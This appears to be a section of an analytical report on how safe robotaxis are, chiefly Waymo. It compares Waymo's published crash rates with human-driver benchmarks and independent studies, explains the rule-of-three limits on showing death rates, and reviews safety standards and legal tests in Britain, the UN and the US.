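| Setting | How closed is the environment? | Is there a safe stop? | How long does a human have? | How bad can one failure be? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless metro | Almost completely | Usually, because signals hold other trains back | Often minutes | Hundreds of casualties |
| Main-line train | Partly, with crossings and open stations | Usually, but up to a kilometre further on | Seconds once an obstacle is visible | Hundreds of casualties |
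| Tram or bus | Hardly, though the route is fixed | Usually, but hard braking can injure passengers | Seconds | Many casualties |
| Robotaxi | Hardly, though the company chooses the area | Often, but not on a freeway or a railway crossing | Seconds while moving, longer once stopped | Usually a few casualties |
| Airliner | Largely, through air traffic control | Only after landing | Minutes at altitude, seconds near the ground | Hundreds of deaths |
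| X-ray reading | Hardly, since any patient may arrive | Yes, by referring the case | Minutes to days | One patient, though the error may recur |

The harm a single failure can cause does not determine how difficult a setting is to automate. A metro accident can injure far more people than a robotaxi crash, yet driverless metros have run for decades because their designers removed most of the surprises and made stopping safe. Reading X-rays is feasible even though the cases vary without limit, because a doctor can take over the difficult ones. A robotaxi has neither a closed environment nor much time for a human to help while it is moving.

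These properties can change within a setting. AutomatedTrain made its task easier by lowering the speed and running without passengers. A robotaxi company can't fence off a city, but it can limit its cars' speed. At 25 mph, a car needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph, so it can more often stop in time when something unexpected happens.

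## How safe are driverless cars without complete training, and how safe must they be?

Almost all the public evidence on robotaxi safety comes from ordinary streets rather than freeways, and most of it concerns one company, Waymo, which publishes its mileage and crash figures on its online safety hub. The latest data on the hub in late November 2026 were those announced on 24 September (Waymo, 2026). They cover 271.3 million rider-only miles driven up to the end of June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

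The hub compares the number of Waymo cars involved in crashes with the number expected if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences. The ranges are calculated from those counts using the exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its own crash rates.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
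|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The ranges are calculated as if the human rates were exact. This introduces little statistical error, since those rates come from billions of miles, but the ranges don't account for any mistake in how Waymo built the benchmark.

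The figure of three serious crashes needs particular care. Waymo's previous release (2026), which covered 220 million miles to the end of March, also implies three. The fleet therefore drove about 50 million more miles without another serious crash, while human drivers would have had about eight over that distance. Part of the reason may be late police reports. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the crash "unknown" if the report has not arrived by publication. If six crashes marked "unknown" later proved serious, the reduction would be about 84 per cent instead of 95.

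### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo calculates the human figures in four steps:

1. It takes police-reported crashes and estimated mileage from the counties where it operates, keeping passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.
2. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. A fleet's record counts its own cars, so comparing it with human crashes per mile would make the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.
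3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.
4. For crashes with any injury, it adds an estimate of those that nobody reported to the police. NHTSA puts these at 32 per cent of the total.

The count includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital* gives Waymo's account of a Miami crash in which another vehicle pushed a police car into a Waymo car waiting at a traffic light. If that crash had happened in one of the hub's five cities, it would count the same as one the Waymo car had caused.

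Without the fourth step, human drivers would be expected to have about 700 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and the reduction would be about 74 per cent. The other two benchmarks don't include this correction and their reductions are at least as large, so it cannot explain the result.

The third step matters more. Multiplying each city's benchmark rate by Waymo's mileage there puts about 553 of the 1,024 expected injury crashes in San Francisco. The benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix.

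*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides an independent check on these rates. The study compared Waymo with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. After correction for unreported crashes, its injury rates for human drivers in Phoenix and Los Angeles are within about 2 per cent of Waymo's estimates. Its corrected rate for San Francisco is about 1.9 per million miles, less than a third of Waymo's estimate, because the study's area includes Oakland and other surrounding places.

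With the lower San Francisco rate, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 71 per cent instead of 82. The lower figure is probably too pessimistic, since much of Waymo's driving there has been in the dense city itself. With either rate, Waymo's cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes.

### What independent researchers found

Teoh and colleagues studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, again without freeways. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, whereas people often don't call the police about a dent. So the researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. They kept 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes, including those they were unsure about.

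That gave Waymo 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent (95 per cent range 60 to 75). Injury crashes were 81 per cent lower (range 68 to 89). The method is subjective, but Waymo would match the human rate only if the researchers had been wrong to exclude about 139 of the 308 crashes they left out.

Some comparisons include too few crashes to mean much. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3 per cent higher than the human rate, but this was based on two crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 per cent higher, based on three crashes, with a range from 62 per cent lower to 269 per cent higher. The hub's larger data set has nine injury crashes with cyclists, where the benchmark predicts 65.

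Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluation because so much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its research partners. The IIHS study only partly meets this demand. Independent researchers conducted it, but they used Waymo's mileage data and the operators' own descriptions of crashes, nearly all of which had some details removed.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint, shows why such descriptions can mislead. Jang had an AI model read operators' reports and decide which vehicle had struck the other. The recorded points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle was the striking one in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as such in only seven of them. Human readers may do better. Airbag counts depend much less on wording because they come from a separate field in the reports.

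Jang's study compares the mix of crashes, which requires no mileage data, so it covers every company that reports to NHTSA. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless vehicles than for human drivers, and the same was probably true of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path. In the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless vehicles were about an eighth as likely to be the vehicle behind as the vehicle in front.

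### Empty cars and extra traffic

In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. An empty car has no passenger to injure, so part of the lower injury rate does not come from better driving. Jang found injuries in 14 per cent of crashes involving empty driverless vehicles and 44 per cent of those involving occupied ones. If crashes with empty cars had caused injuries as often as crashes with occupied ones, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would be roughly 285, and the reduction would be 72 per cent. This adjustment is crude because empty and occupied cars may travel at different times and on different roads.

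The airbag figures are a better check because a Waymo car's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes in which airbags deployed also fell by 82 per cent. Newer vehicles don't explain the difference either. According to the hub, a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re found that Waymo cars had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than human drivers in recent models.

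Driverless cars also add traffic when they drive empty. In the opinion article *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, climate campaigner Hatlestad (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had no passenger for nearly half of the 121 million miles they drove in California over 18 months. Waymo replies on its hub that it would cause a net increase in crashes only if it increased total driving by more than 80 per cent.

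That threshold is wrong because a robotaxi's effect on safety depends on what it replaces. At 18 per cent of the human injury-crash rate, a Waymo car could drive about 5.6 miles for each human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. But if the passenger would otherwise have taken a bus that was running anyway, the ride replaces no driving, and every mile adds some risk.

### Other companies

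No comparable rate exists for other robotaxi operators. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, 10 for Zoox and 10 for all the remaining companies, but these include crashes during supervised test drives. None of these companies publishes the driverless mileage needed to calculate a rate, so the counts alone can't show whether a company's safety record is good or poor.

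Tesla started its robotaxi service in 2025, after the study period, so the IIHS study doesn't cover it. Baidu's robotaxis drive mainly in China, where NHTSA's reporting rules don't apply. Waymo's results can't be used to judge the safety of either company's vehicles, which use different sensors and software. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply even to Waymo's future locations.

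### What a crash count leaves out

The comparison covers only surface streets, so it excludes the freeway failures that led to California's ban. Including freeways would not have changed the result much, because the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions. A crash count does not distinguish a car that drives among road workers without hitting them from one that stays out of the closed lane.

Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) makes the same point about cars that pass school buses or block emergency crews. If a patient dies because a stopped robotaxi delayed an ambulance, the death will not appear in Waymo's figures. The hub also leaves out collisions in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if the car's behaviour contributed. Police data leave out untouched vehicles too, so the comparison is fair, but the count is less useful as a measure of total harm.

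### Fast reactions in Santa Monica

The Santa Monica collision of 23 January 2026 shows that a low crash rate best measures skills such as quick braking. Waymo said its car braked from 17 mph to below 6 mph before it hit the girl who had run out, and that its model predicted an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

Suppose, with an invented distance, that she appeared 6 metres ahead of a car that can brake at 7 m/s²:

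| Speed when she appears | Brakes after 0.3 seconds | Brakes after 0.8 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | hits her at about 5 mph | hits her at 17 mph |
| 10 mph | stops 3 metres short | stops 1 metre short |

Reacting half a second sooner makes a large difference at 17 mph, and a computer that monitors the road constantly will often react that much sooner, but at 10 mph even the slower driver stops in time. NHTSA opened an inquiry covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles, in part to examine whether the car was driven carefully enough so close to an elementary school at drop-off time. Waymo's comparison with an attentive driver doesn't address that question, because it takes the car's initial speed as given.

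A child running out from behind a parked car is a familiar danger, and the hub gives pedestrians who appear this way as an example of a challenge its fleet meets regularly. The right response is obvious, and the car only needs to make it quickly. When a road worker holds up a stop sign, the car must also judge when to drive on. It can stop within a tenth of a second and still drive on too early, as one car did in May when traffic hid the police officer who had stopped it.

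Most injury crashes involve familiar dangers. Crashes between vehicles at intersections account for 404 of the 1,024 injury crashes in the hub's benchmark, and Waymo's cars had 15 such crashes. Fast reactions and constant attention can prevent many of these crashes, even if the system doesn't understand unusual scenes.

Waymo argues on the hub that its cars must be able to handle many of the challenges human drivers face, because its crash rates would otherwise be higher. This is persuasive for challenges common enough to affect the rates. But the rates provide little evidence about how the cars would handle a situation that occurs once in 300 million miles, which the fleet may never have met. They also reflect the work of remote assistants as well as the cars' own driving.

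### How many miles would settle the question of deaths?

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, and says it has not driven far enough to find a statistically significant difference. The distance needed follows from a short calculation. Suppose deaths occur at random at a rate of λ per mile. The probability of no deaths in n miles is

exp(−λn)

If a fleet has had no deaths in n miles, we can reject with 95 per cent confidence any rate that would have made such a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The highest rate that remains satisfies

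exp(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied it to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show that its rate was lower. For 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph, that would take 12.5 years. Waymo's fleet, at more than 4 million miles a week, can do it in under 16 months, and the hub's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the required distance.

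However, the test requires that nobody has died. Each death raises the distance needed for the same conclusion:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

The test also rejects many good fleets. A fleet with half the death rate of human drivers would have a 22 per cent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. Estimating it to within 20 per cent of the true value would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

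*Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) counts three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars by 28 August 2026, none of them judged to be Waymo's fault. According to early police findings in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, an SUV struck a man who had entered a Dallas road on 7 August, and he fell into the opposite lane, where he and a Waymo car collided. Waymo said its car had detected him and slowed to about 5 mph.

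The Dallas death happened outside the hub's cities and after its data ends. If it is one of Metzger's three, at most two of the fatal collisions happened within the 271.3 million miles. In the IIHS study, human drivers in Waymo's areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or once per 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. The rate is higher than the national death rate partly because a collision between two cars counts once for each driver.

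Two fatal crashes against an expected six is encouraging but not conclusive, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 96 per cent fewer fatal crashes than human drivers to 20 per cent more. The 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes can't be assumed to apply to deaths either. Serious crashes include fatal ones, and as many as two of Waymo's three may have been fatal, compared with roughly one in ten for human drivers.

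If Waymo's cars have caused no deaths, the rule of three puts the rate of deaths they cause below 1.1 per 100 million miles. The human figure of 1.09 includes deaths regardless of who was at fault, so a fair comparison would need a lower human figure.

### Safety levels that no test can show

Matching human drivers is a modest goal by the standards of aviation, where engineers aim for catastrophic failure rates of around one per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that testing could not demonstrate that a system meets this target.

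By the rule of three, ruling out one failure in a billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for one machine. The 4,488 vehicles covered by Waymo's recalls would need 76 years, even if they all drove day and night. A fleet can demonstrate the human level of about one death per million hours by driving, but not the target that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set for Mobileye, which is a thousand times stricter.

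Butler and Finelli argued that combining several independently written programs does not avoid the testing problem. Each program would need to be only moderately reliable, but someone would first have to show that the programs fail independently, which is just as hard to test. The same difficulty arises with cameras and radar, which may fail together.

All these calculations also assume that the system stays the same while the miles accumulate. Waymo's figures combine every software version since driverless service began. The justification given on the hub is that researchers have long grouped different makers' emergency braking systems in the same way. That is reasonable for judging the technology's effect so far, but the next release could still be worse. The August 2025 release made cars drive past stopped school buses, a fault that the earlier mileage could not have revealed.

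If a new version replaced the old one every six weeks, each would drive 24 million miles at 4 million miles a week. If nobody died, the rule of three would show only that the version's death rate was below one per 8 million miles, a limit about 12 times the human rate. Over the same distance, Waymo's cars would have about 16 injury crashes at their present rate, compared with 90 for human drivers. A doubling of the injury rate would probably be noticeable within weeks, but a doubling of the death rate alone could go unnoticed for years.

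### What standards require instead

Since no fleet can test every scenario, the main standards ask developers to argue that the residual risk is acceptable. ISO 21448 (2022) deals with harm that occurs when no component is broken, for instance because perception software misreads a scene. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. In the terms of this report's examples:

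| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A fixed stop sign in daylight | A hand-held stop sign |
| Unknown | A strange object that the car passes safely | An electric scooter, before anyone had foreseen one |

The standard requires developers to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios to an acceptable level, and to search for unknown ones until they have good evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. It doesn't require that no unknown hazardous scenarios remain. Some of the evidence could come from the Good-Turing estimate, which uses the number of situations seen only once.

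The two hazardous groups therefore call for different evidence. Stopped school buses were a known hazard for Waymo by autumn 2025. From then on, the company needed evidence about that specific situation, and a low overall crash rate could not replace it.

UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. Koopman led the work on the first version. For example, a safety case might include the claim that the car waits for stopped school buses, supported by three smaller claims: the perception software recognises the bus's signals, the planner keeps the car still while they are active, and assistants answer correctly when asked. Each of these would need test results and a limit that triggers action if the fleet exceeds it.

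UL 4600 lists matters that the safety argument must address and calls for an independent assessment. It doesn't set an acceptable number of deaths or prescribe a test that every car must pass. This flexibility suits a new technology, but a company that writes its own argument can choose convenient claims, and outsiders usually see only a summary. Waymo says it uses a safety case to decide whether a release is ready, with "absence of unreasonable risk" as the goal. It also says its crash statistics are not meant to establish what is safe enough.

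### What the law requires

Legal tests compare the system with a human driver, but not always with the average one.

| Jurisdiction | Test | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Safety principles must aim for at least the safety of "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall | Passed in May 2024, with full implementation planned for the second half of 2027 |
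| UN rules on automated driving | At least as safe as a competent human driver | Adopted in June 2026, but countries still have to put them into effect |
| United States, federal law | No performance test for driverless systems, though companies must recall defective vehicles | NHTSA is developing the first standards |

NHTSA said in July 2026 that it was speeding up its work on these standards, according to Streetsblog USA. Until they exist, a company can start a service without showing federal regulators that its system drives well, though states such as California require permits.

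"Careful and competent" is a stricter test than the human average in Waymo's benchmark. Teoh and colleagues point out that the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a driverless car "safe". If, hypothetically, such drivers caused half of all injury crashes but drove few of the miles, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes compared with everyone else would be about 64 per cent instead of 82, and it would still comfortably pass the stricter test on injuries.

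It is harder to decide whether the British test compares a driverless car with a careful and competent driver over a year's driving or in each situation. Such a driver has some crashes, but does not pass a stopped school bus with its lights flashing. The test could accept a car that occasionally passes one if it applies to average performance, but not if it is a standard of conduct for each situation.

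### Is a good average enough?

Jonathan Adkins, chief executive of the Governors Highway Safety Association, argues that driverless cars should be judged by their average safety record. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' record. In a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, he says that consistent data over millions of miles should count for more than "a single viral video".

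Crash figures support his argument. Waymo took eight weeks to repair the school-bus defect of 2025, and it linked no collisions to the defect. Its cars were driving about 2 million miles a week at the time. At the hub's rates, human drivers would have had about six more injury crashes a week than Waymo's cars over that distance. If regulators had stopped the whole fleet for those eight weeks, and its passengers had travelled with average human drivers instead, there would have been about 50 more injury crashes.

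The lack of collisions is weak evidence of safety. Austin recorded 24 violations by mid-January, apparently without an injury. By the rule of three, that shows only that the chance of hitting someone is below about one in eight per violation, a limit far above any acceptable risk to a child leaving a bus.

A good average safety record also doesn't excuse a failure that the company can easily prevent. A person who has driven safely for thirty years still gets a ticket for passing a stopped school bus. The same reasoning applies more strongly to a fleet, because its cars share software and a fault in one release can affect thousands of them until the company removes it.

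People who judge driverless cars by their average safety record are right that a regulator who stopped the service after every known failure could cause more injuries than it prevented. But regulators can usually restrict part of a service instead of stopping all of it. California's ban removed Waymo's cars from freeways, where the company had published no safety comparison and had twice failed to keep them out of closed lanes. The cars could still drive on city streets, where Waymo had measured all of its safety advantage.
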